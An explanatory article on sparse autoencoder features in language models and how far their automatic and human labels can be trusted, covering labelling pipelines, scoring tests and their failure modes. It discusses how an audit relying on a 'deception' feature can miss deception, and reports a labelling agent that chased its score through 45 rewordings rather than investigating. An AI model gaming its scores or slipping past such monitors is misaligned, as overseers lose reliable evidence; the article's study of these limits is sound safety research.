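# Can People Trust the Labels Given to Features Found Inside Language Models?

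## What a feature is and what its label claims

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a large language model into thousands or millions of units called features. A person or another language model then gives each feature a short label, such as "plural nouns" or "deception". How far to trust a label depends on what a feature is and on how much the reader takes the label to mean.

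### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, called the activation, which is a list of often thousands of numbers. Each built-in coordinate of a layer is a neuron. In language models, a neuron rarely stands for one recognisable thing, which makes the vector hard to interpret one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single coherent thing is called monosemantic.

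The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more properties of text than it has neurons by storing each property as a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one property is present, others seem slightly present too. The network can still work well if the properties are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once.

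Elhage and colleagues observed this in a toy network that had to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Levine (2026) calculates in *Math for AI safety* that if two neighbouring properties in that pentagon are both present at strength 1, interference causes a reading of 1.31 for either one.

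Superposition may not fully explain why neurons are mixed. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, and the neurons were still mixed. They explain this with a model that has one on-off neuron and is trained on four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two kinds, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron.

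### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If the useful units are directions rather than neurons, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does it by learning to rebuild activations from a few parts at a time. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard form, where x is the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x_hat = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line turns x into a much longer list f, with one number per feature. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second line multiplies each column of W_dec by its number in f and adds the results to produce the rebuilt vector x_hat. A feature therefore has an activation on each token (its number in f) and a direction (its column in W_dec). The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. According to Kim and colleagues, typical dictionaries have 16,384 to 262,144 features, of which usually fewer than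 1% are active on a given input.

Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b to make one quantity small, averaged over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x_hat‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

The squared distance penalizes poor reconstruction. The sum penalizes activating many features or activating them strongly, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty relative to the first. Some newer designs cap the number of active features instead.

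Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, store three colours in two neurons. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is −0.5 for both green and blue, so its value alone does not distinguish them. An SAE that uses exactly these directions for its three features and its encoder, with offsets of zero, is small enough to work through by hand. Pure red gives x = (1, 0). The products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so f = (1, 0, 0). The rebuilt vector is (1, 0), which equals x. Red and green together give x = (0.5, 0.87) and f = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right two features are active, but at half strength, so the rebuilt vector is half as long as it should be. The loss is λ for pure red and 0.25 + λ for the pair.

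The same plane also allows an error that the loss does not reveal. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red with one third of red and nothing else has the vector (0.33, 0), and so does a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. Given that vector, the SAE returns f = (0.33, 0, 0) and rebuilds the vector exactly at a very low loss, even if the colour was salmon and the answer is wrong. Only the assumption that at most two colours mix at a time rules out salmon, and for a real language model nobody can look up whether the corresponding assumption holds.

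Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the point on a larger scale with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some common and most rare. They trained four types of SAE on these activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. So reconstructing activations well is weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions that make them up.

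The loss contains no words or concepts, so swapping the names "red" and "blue" in the example would not change any of the numbers. Each label is added afterwards, usually by a language model that looks at pieces of text on which the feature fires, and there is no known correct label to check it against. The loss also leaves out the language model's output. Bricken and colleagues stress that their SAE learns from activations alone, so a feature could in principle reflect a pattern in the training text that the model does not use.

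Part of the difficulty is that the word "feature" is used in two senses. Elhage and colleagues use it for something that belongs to the model. They consider three definitions without firmly committing to any: an arbitrary function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. People who work with SAEs mostly use it to mean one learned unit of a dictionary. Labels attach to these learned units, but readers can easily read them as names for the properties in the model.

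### Five ways to read "plural nouns"

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAEs in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to study how language models make verbs agree with their subjects, and labelled the features they found by hand. The most common label in their published list is "Plural nouns", which a reader can take to mean at least five different things. The table lists these from the most modest claim to the most ambitious.

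| Claim | What the reader takes "plural nouns" to mean | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Plural nouns are what the examples shown to the labeller have in common | Examples in that set where the feature fires on something else |
| Coverage | The feature fires on plural nouns in any text, and on little else | New plural nouns on which it stays silent, or new text without any on which it fires |
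| Identification | This is the plural-noun feature | A second feature of which the label is equally true |
| Role | The model uses the feature to handle plurals, for example to choose "are" over "is" | Forcing the feature off or up and finding the choice of verb unchanged |
| Kind | The model has a concept of plural noun, and the feature is that concept | Evidence that the model groups words along other lines, so that findings about some plural nouns do not carry over to the rest |

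A label can even fail to fit the feature's strongest examples. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophical paper, discusses a feature whose automatic label describes physical actions involving force or effort. The feature's strongest examples look more like verbs that take a body part as an argument.

A label can fit every example and still be wrong about new text. One feature in the model Qwen3-4b was labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'". According to *SAGE* (2025), which presents a tool for testing labels, the feature detects only "can't". The label fits examples of "can't", but it also implies that the feature detects "don't" and "won't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that did not activate on sentences written to match the label. It responds instead to the word "Hates" in film titles.

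To varying degrees, a feature may fire on text its label doesn't describe and miss text that it does. Bricken and colleagues checked for both with a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 98% at activations above 5 but only 25% at the faintest activations, so the label is much more reliable when the feature fires strongly. The feature also misses some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different feature fires instead.

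Even a label with perfect coverage may be equally true of other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted the labels in the list from Marks and colleagues and found "plural nouns" on 101 of 722 features, across 18 layers of two models. Some of these labels have notes beside them, such as "algebra contexts", that narrow the description, but a reader who sees only the label cannot tell which of the 101 features it refers to.

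Adding the note might single out one feature, but the label would still describe only when the feature fires, not what the model does with it. Marks and colleagues compare inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measure how far each feature shifts the model's preference between "is" and "are". In the mechanism they reconstruct, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote a verb form. Their labels describe both kinds, with "plural nouns" and "promotes plural verbs" in the same list. Reading "plural nouns" as a description of the feature's effect on the verb adds a claim that needs its own evidence.

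That evidence comes from intervention, which means forcing a feature's activation to change and observing the output. It is less decisive than the table suggests. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may have redundant pathways, so that switching off a feature it uses changes nothing. They also warn that a forced change can alter the output by a route the model does not normally take.

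The step from role to kind is the hardest to test. Suppose a feature fires on plural nouns and pushes the model towards "are". A second SAE trained on the same layer might instead have separate features for "plural animate nouns" and "plural inanimate nouns". Both labels appear in the list from Marks and colleagues. If both SAEs rebuild the activations equally well, it is unclear whether "plural nouns" names something in the model or a convenient way of dividing up its activations.

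A label may also be only roughly right. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) matched SAE features to the first letters of words. In the most common case, 55% of the pairings, the feature fired on nearly all the tokens that begin with the letter (a median of 97%), but the full set of tokens it fired on was 2.7 times as large. The SAE had learned something closer to "this letter near the start". Bricken and colleagues take no side on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They report that a second model, trained from a different random start, yielded an Arabic-script feature whose activations correlate at 0.91 with those of the original feature. They read such matches as a hint that features exist beyond a single model.

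The five claims are ordered by ambition, but the more ambitious ones don't strictly imply the others. A label could be right about a feature's role but imprecise about when it fires. Bricken and colleagues used their own checklist for individual features. They checked whether the feature fires only in the expected context, whether it fires whenever that context occurs, whether it has fitting effects on the output, whether it is more than a renamed neuron, and whether it appears in another model. Few labels are tested this thoroughly. But the checklist doesn't cover whether the label distinguishes the feature from others, even though the same work names several other features that fire on Arabic and related scripts.

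### Who reads labels, and how much they need

Most people who look at labels do so on Neuronpedia, a public website created by Johnny Lin. According to its launch post, *announcing neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, it began by crowdsourcing explanations of neurons and then turned to SAEs. Visitors can now search more than 50 million features and other vectors by the wording of their labels. Each feature has a page with its label, the texts on which it fires most strongly, and a box for trying out new text. One page has the label "concepts related to the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models", with the name of the small language model that wrote it, gpt-4o-mini, underneath.

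A label that fits the feature's examples is good enough for browsing. Someone who searches for "video compression" wants to get close to the right feature, and can use the examples on the page to correct a clumsy label.

Researchers also use labels in bulk, often without opening the features' pages. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up 140 features that seemed to track the quality of a summary and sorted them by what their descriptions mentioned. Neuronpedia had descriptions for 113 of them, all written by one small model from the strongest examples. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that automatic explanations can be too broad, but shows that a classifier that reads only their text can sort features into story categories better than chance. This reasonably supports using labels as rough statistical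 data, since errors on single features matter less when there are thousands of them, but it gives little support to a conclusion that rests on one feature.

Safety work often rests on one feature or a handful. Kim and colleagues built their system for researchers who inspect features before analyses such as safety audits. Suppose an auditor finds a feature labeled "deception", runs the model through a thousand conversations, sees no activity in the feature, and reports that the model was not being deceptive. The auditor is assuming that the feature fires whenever deception occurs, which is one half of coverage, that no other feature carries the deception in these conversations, and that the model relies on this feature when it deceives. The auditor is also assuming that what the model represents as one thing matches what the auditor means by "deception". Lamsiyah and colleagues call a feature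 description "a hypothesis about its behavior". They class a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples, as the auditor's label may.

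## How language models and people write the labels

A dictionary with hundreds of thousands of features is too large for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. The labels depend heavily on which snippets of text the models receive.

### From a corpus to a phrase

The procedure was first used on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's model GPT-4 text on which a neuron in the older and much smaller GPT-2 fired, and had it write a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation was scored by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 in an announcement with the same title, which AI Singapore reposted in 2024. OpenAI called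 the explanations imperfect and said that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than people's. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

Bricken and colleagues soon applied the procedure to SAE features, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) scaled it up in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their open-source tool, Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, first runs the target model and its SAE over a corpus and records where each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of general text, in stretches of 256 tokens.

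A feature can't be labeled from a corpus in which it never fires. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% per layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

Next, Delphi picks 40 activating examples for each feature, all 32 tokens long. The labeller, Llama 3.1 70B in most of these experiments, receives them with the active tokens between double angle brackets and the activations listed underneath. Snippets this short can't show a pattern that runs over several paragraphs, and Paulo and colleagues expect Delphi to miss features that respond to such patterns.

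The prompt contains worked examples for the labeller to imitate. One example has three snippets, with the active phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." That label fits the snippets, but three snippets are too few to show whether the feature would also fire on a gloomy idiom such as "kick the bucket", so the labeller is guessing about what else the feature covers.

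The instructions also call for a short description, rule out lists of possible interpretations, and allow the labeller to leave uninformative examples unmentioned. This makes labels easy to read, but if a feature responds to two unrelated things, the labeller has to choose one or find a phrase vague enough to cover both. The labeller can also easily dismiss an example as uninformative because it doesn't fit the emerging pattern.

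Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features this way costs only $200. They measured the labels' accuracy with a detection test, in which a scorer uses the label to decide which texts activate the feature. A random label gets about half of them right. Using a stronger model to write the labels helped only up to a point. Median accuracy was 0.70 for labels from the small Llama 3.1 8B, 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Showing the labeller 40 examples instead of 10 raised median accuracy from 0.71 to 0.74, and showing it 60 brought no further gain.

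### How the choice of examples changes the label

Delphi can show the labeller a feature's strongest examples or a sample from all levels of activation. The strongest examples tend to look clean, but Parkhamchuk and Payne, who examined Delphi's labels by hand, point out that weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier.

Paulo and colleagues describe one feature for which the wider sample produced a better label and one for which it produced a worse label. The labeller described the first feature as being about buffers, things that separate or protect, when it was given the strongest examples. It wrote a broader label when given the wider sample, adding "buff" and "Buffy", the title character of a television show. Detection accuracy was 0.74 for the narrow label and 0.93 for the broad one. The feature apparently responds to spelling as well as meaning, which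 is hard to guess from its strongest examples.

The second feature's strongest examples made its pattern obvious and led to a label about food and leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89. The spread sample included weaker examples that hid this pattern, and it led to a vague label about tokens near prepositions and articles, whose accuracy of 0.54 was barely better than chance.

Over several hundred features, labels written from examples spread across activation levels had a median accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for labels written from the strongest examples. The test drew on all levels of activation, which favours labels written from a spread sample. So the choice of examples matters little for statistics over a whole dictionary, but it can determine whether the label on a particular feature is any good.

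The corpus can change a label even more. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018. They then looked at the ten sentences from each source that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three corpora. Those from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Those from Wikipedia opened with a date and described an event, such as the ramming of a German bomber in 1940. Those from novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A labeller who saw only one corpus could have written a confident label, but it would have had nothing in common with the labels written from the other two.

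Other neurons showed the same thing. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random draws. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also repeated the exercise with random directions in BERT's activation space. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top examples for these directions, slightly more than for real neurons. A clear pattern in the top examples was therefore not evidence that BERT used a neuron or direction for anything in particular.

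They propose a mostly geometric explanation. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each corpus occupies its own region of the space. If you picked the ten northernmost houses in each of four towns, the ten in any one town would probably be neighbours and look alike, but their style would have nothing to do with north. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which certain words became steadily more or less common across corpora, and others where this held only within one corpus, so they don't conclude that every direction is meaningless.

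It is unclear how far this holds for SAE features. The annotators looked at only 25 neurons, and BERT's vectors here stood for whole sentences rather than single tokens. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so its top examples are less likely to be just the texts that lie furthest in some direction. Delphi's corpus is also more varied than a collection of Quora questions. But Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to check an interpretation on several datasets is still sound. An auditor who applies a label written from web pages to chat transcripts is assuming that the feature behaves similarly in both.

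### Labellers that read the feature's direction

Two systems from 2026 insert a feature's direction into the internal activations of a language model trained to describe it. This lets them label the feature without using any examples.

*SAEExplainer* first trains a model, the labeller, to reproduce ordinary Neuronpedia labels from a feature's direction alone. The labeller then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features. A second model writes four short texts to match each candidate, and *SAEExplainer* runs these texts through the target model to measure how strongly the feature fires. The candidate whose texts activate the feature most becomes the preferred answer, and the rejected answer is usually a plausible candidate whose texts activate it less. Training on these pairs makes the labeller more likely to write labels like the preferred ones, and a second round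 repeats the process with the improved labeller.

The labels become more specific as training progresses. For one feature, the first stage of training gave the label "HTML tags and their attributes". The next stage's label was about the opening tag of a table footnote, and the last stage's was about the tags for superscript. All of the test texts written from the last label activated the feature strongly, while none of those written from the first two did.

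*SAEExplainer* also tests labels on people. For each of 50 features, three annotators read a label and two texts with similar meanings, then picked the text they thought activated the feature. Guessing would give 25 correct answers. The annotators averaged 31 with Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote, 40.7 with labels from Claude, and 43.7 with labels from the trained system. The test was small but direct, and the default labels helped these annotators surprisingly little.

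The training can favor narrow labels. A candidate's reward is the single highest activation among its four texts, so a label that names one strong trigger can beat a label that describes the feature's full range. When the researchers raised the number of candidates from two to ten, the labels got better at producing strong activations but worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. *SAEExplainer* attributes this to the labels becoming narrower in meaning.

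Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also trained on Neuronpedia labels, but first they checked the labels of 200 random features from a dictionary of 262,000 for the model Gemma 3 27B. For 155 features, the strongest examples did not show a coherent enough pattern. The existing label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. They therefore had another language model filter the labels and trained only on those that passed.

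Meng and colleagues argue that labels written from examples describe what the texts have in common, whereas a labeller that reads the feature's direction describes what the feature itself represents. The argument has some force, since the direction doesn't depend on which examples someone selected. But the labeller was trained on labels that another model wrote from examples, and they warn that it may inherit the errors in those labels. The direction also determines only what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. The labeller never receives the SAE's encoder, which determines when the feature fires.

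The evaluation doesn't settle this either, because it measures agreement with existing labels. The best version agreed with 52 to 81% of the filtered labels, depending on the test set. The judge leniently counted a broader or narrower version of the same concept as agreement. A few of the new labels look better than the old ones. For example, one feature activates most strongly on the word "forever" in many different contexts. Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained labeller wrote "forever".

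### Whether people write better labels

Machine labels are uneven, but the evidence is mixed on whether experts with time to investigate can improve on them. People did better than GPT-4 in OpenAI's 2023 work. Paulo and colleagues later had a human label 100 features and found no difference on the detection test, with a median score of 0.74 for both the human and Llama 3.1 70B.

Parkhamchuk and Payne got a more surprising result. They worked in SPAR, a research mentoring programme, and began with the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They obtained a human label for each feature and judged whether Delphi's label was accurate, clear and concise. Delphi's label failed for 19 of the 50:

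| What was wrong with the label | Features |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input, although the feature is better described by the output it promotes | 7 |
| Unclear or far too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One of the factually wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". One of the unreadable labels was an 89-word list of days and times, for a feature that tracks dates and times in event announcements. The 38% failure rate is imprecise. Even if the first 50 features are typical of the rest, a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

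Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to write better labels, using a language model with tools for writing test sentences, sampling weak activations and steering the target model. They compared its labels for 27 features with Delphi's and with labels from human experts, who could test prompts and steer the model on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the machine labels and was also the scorer.

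| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

Fuzzing resembles detection, except that the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked. The embedding score instead compares numerical representations of the label and the texts. When all three measures were averaged, the human label came first for only one of the 27 features.

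The experts may have written worse labels. Someone who tests many unusual cases may describe those cases and neglect most of the activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect instead that the experts' labels were more accurate and that the scorer handled the qualifications in them badly.

Their clearest example supports their claim. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and this label scored 59%. A scorer that applied the expert's label correctly would still pick out every text containing "so far". The additions could cause false alarms only in texts with "thus far" or "to date", and these are too rare in ordinary text to explain a drop of nearly 40 points, so most of the drop must come from the scorer misapplying the label.

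The averages also fit this explanation. The human labels are far behind on the two measures that depend on Claude Haiku's judgement, but almost level on the embedding score, which doesn't. On the five features with the simplest patterns, where a single token accounts for at least half of all activations, the human labels are about 20 points behind Delphi, averaged over the three measures. Experts are unlikely to have misunderstood those features. However, the embedding score is a crude measure. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate labels, the ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the embedding score, compared with 0.59 with detection.

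In the study by Paulo and colleagues, a person's labels for 100 features scored as well as a language model's when Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer, so the scoring can't be biased against human labels in general. The problem is more likely the style that Parkhamchuk and Payne asked for, in which a label covers edge cases and effects on the output. They call the experts' labels better by their own criteria, but no independent readers checked whether the labels predict the features better.

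The scoring explanation seems more likely to account for most of the gap, but it rests on 27 features and one scorer, a small model by current standards. Stronger scorers might follow the qualifications. A more convincing test would ask people to pick out the activating texts using both kinds of label, as the annotators for *SAEExplainer* did with machine labels.

The agent's behaviour shows the risk of using such scores as a target. It rarely steered the target model because the results didn't raise its score, although steering could have exposed the features that are best described by their output. In one run it tried 45 rewordings of a label for a gain of 2%, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the label with the highest score beat both the agent and Delphi. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, thousands of times the estimate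 for Delphi.

### Whether the label or the feature is at fault

A bad label can be the labeller's fault, but some features may have no pattern that a short phrase could describe. Parkhamchuk and Payne found weak evidence that such features exist. The best score any method achieved averaged 91.6% for features concentrated on one token and 76.7% for features spread over many.

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to separate the two causes. The system shows examples that activate a feature, drawn from all levels of activation, beside labels from three language models and each label's score. Three researchers experienced in interpretability each spent about two hours using it to sort the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B.

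In the final tallies, 45 to 51% of the features were well explained. Another 43 to 46% were noisy, firing on mixed examples with no coherent pattern. Only 5 to 9% had a visible pattern that the label missed. If this is right, better labellers would fix few of the failures, because most of them come from the SAE.

But these shares are rough. Each expert placed only 85 to 106 features in a final category, and a classifier trained on those decisions sorted the other 16,000 or so. Kim and colleagues checked the results against a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used the macro-F1 score, which averages performance over the five categories and equals 1 when every decision is right. The experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many ambiguous features, so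 the classifier may do better on features outside it, but nobody has measured that.

The experts also disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 between them. They differed mainly in strictness. Some experts called a feature noisy where others accepted the label.

Scores alone were much worse than experts at catching noisy features. Kim and colleagues tested a rule that sorted features by the system's default thresholds, with no human judgement. It accepted 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained and correctly identified only 10%. The experts and the classifier together identified 67 to 87%, but they also rejected more good labels. They recognised 55 to 75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the rule.

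The order in which people see the evidence may also matter. One expert read the machine labels before the examples. For a feature whose labels centred on "missing", this expert found few matches and rejected the labels, then accepted them after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other verdicts in a similar way. Kim and colleagues attribute these reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first idea one meets, and report none from the two experts who read the examples first. Another possibility is that the label helped the expert notice a real pattern that was easy to miss.

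Estimates of how many labels are good vary widely. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that 62% of the labels in their sample were good, Kim and colleagues found about half, and Meng and colleagues found 11.5%. Meng and colleagues studied by far the largest dictionary, but its size probably doesn't explain their low figure, because Paulo and colleagues found slightly higher scores for a dictionary of 131,000 features than for one of 16,000. These three estimates also come from different models and use different standards for a good label.

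## How labels are scored

A label's score measures how well a scorer, usually a language model, can use the label to predict when the feature fires. How much we can conclude from the score depends on what the scorer had to predict and for which texts.

### Three prediction tests

Simulation is the test that Bills and colleagues used for their neuron labels. The scorer predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a over all the tokens in the test:

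r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

The bars mark averages. Suppose the activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 4 and 0 score a perfect 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If the scorer also predicts 4 for the second token, the score falls to 0.58.

Researchers usually run simulation on a mix of random texts and texts on which the neuron fires most strongly. The strongly activating texts resemble the examples that the labeller was given, so simulation mainly tests fit and tests coverage only a little. A scorer can also raise its score just by recognising which texts activate the neuron. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, calculated how much this could matter for 400 of the neurons that OpenAI labelled. Predicting a text's true average activation for every token in it would score 0.288 on average, compared with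 0.160 for GPT-4's actual simulations.

Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs $18,700 by simulation if the scorer predicts one token at a time, compared with $588 by detection. They also argue that when a feature is nearly always inactive, whether it fires matters more than how strongly, so its label should work as a yes-or-no classifier.

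In detection, the scorer reads whole texts, five at a time, and judges whether the feature fires on each. Paulo and colleagues use 100 texts on which the feature fires, spread evenly over ten levels of activation, and 100 on which it is silent. The score is the share of correct answers. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses much the same measure as its interpretability score, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). Because the texts include weak activations and silent texts, detection tests coverage, but only at the level of whole texts.

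The scorer also has to interpret the label. One worked example in the detection prompt has the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." The sample answer accepts a text about a tackle and a guard but rejects one about a defensive end, which is inconsistent whether the label covers all positions or only tight ends. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found many ambiguous labels, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", which is equally vague.

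In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked with double angle brackets, and the scorer judges whether all the marked tokens fit the label. The brackets mark active tokens in texts where the feature fires, and tokens chosen by the program in texts where it doesn't. With the football label, the scorer should accept brackets around "tight end" and reject brackets around "about" and "men". Fuzzing therefore also tests coverage, but of tokens rather than texts.

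The same label can score very differently on different tests. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "is" in phrases like "This is needed". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it picks out the right word, but 0.43 on detection because almost any text contains such a verb. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could distinguish addresses from other text but couldn't identify which part of an address the feature fires on. People's ratings of 81 labels correlated about equally with simulation and detection scores, and more strongly with fuzzing scores, at a rank correlation of 0.69.

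None of the three tests can show what a feature does in the model, which requires intervention, or whether the label names one of the model's own concepts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often get similar scores whether the network they are trained on is itself trained or has random weights. When the silent texts are a random sample, the tests also provide little evidence that a label distinguishes its feature from others, because a label can pass while being equally true of a neighbouring feature.

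### What a balanced test leaves out

Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active on less than 0.1% of ordinary text, so a test with equal numbers of firing and silent texts is very unlike ordinary text. Precision and recall make this difference visible. Precision is the share of label-matching texts that activate the feature. Recall is the share of feature-activating texts that match the label. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

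In an invented example, a scorer using a feature's label flags 85% of the texts on which the feature fires and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The table compares the results on a balanced test with those on a million ordinary texts, assuming the feature fires on 1 in 1,000 of them.

| | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Firing texts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Firing texts flagged | 85 | 850 |
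| Silent texts | 100 | 999,000 |
| Silent texts flagged | 10 | 99,900 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 89.5% | 0.8% |
| Recall | 85% | 85% |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

On ordinary text, the scorer flags 100,750 texts, but the feature fires on only 850 of them. An accuracy of 90% doesn't show that the label is good, because a label that matched none of the texts would be 99.9% accurate.

Whether this matters depends on what people infer from the feature. Someone who concludes that a text fits the label because the feature fires relies on recall, which is the same in both columns. The auditor who reports no deception because a "deception" feature stayed silent relies on precision. If the scorer has applied the label correctly, 10.1% of all the texts in this example fit the label, as do 10.0% of the texts on which the feature is silent, so the feature's silence is almost no evidence that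 a text doesn't fit the label.

A balanced test of the usual size can't rule this out. To reach even 50% precision, the scorer would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 texts where the feature is inactive. If it flags none of 100 such texts, its true error rate on them could still be about 3%, which would put its precision for this feature under 3%.

### High scores for wrong labels

In 2023, Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 labels at random from the about 1,700 that had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6%.

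The researchers tested each label for precision and recall. For precision, the model GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence, and they checked whether the neuron fired on them. For recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label. A manual check found that more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

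Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. The recall figure means that half of the time when one of these neurons fired, its label did not cover the case. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The same labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the labels did carry information about their own neurons.

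F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. A weak correlation is partly expected because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow range is a poor guide to how well the score separates good labels from bad ones overall. Still, among these top-scoring labels, a higher score did not indicate a better label.

Huang and colleagues explain how a half-wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation test uses ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. All five strong texts contain "2000", and the label predicts them correctly. The error can show up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share p of the corpus does, the probability of that is

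1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is 0.1%, the test fails to catch the faulty label 99.5% of the time. If the test instead used texts based on the label, about half of them would contain "2001", the neuron would not activate on those, and the measured precision would be 0.50.

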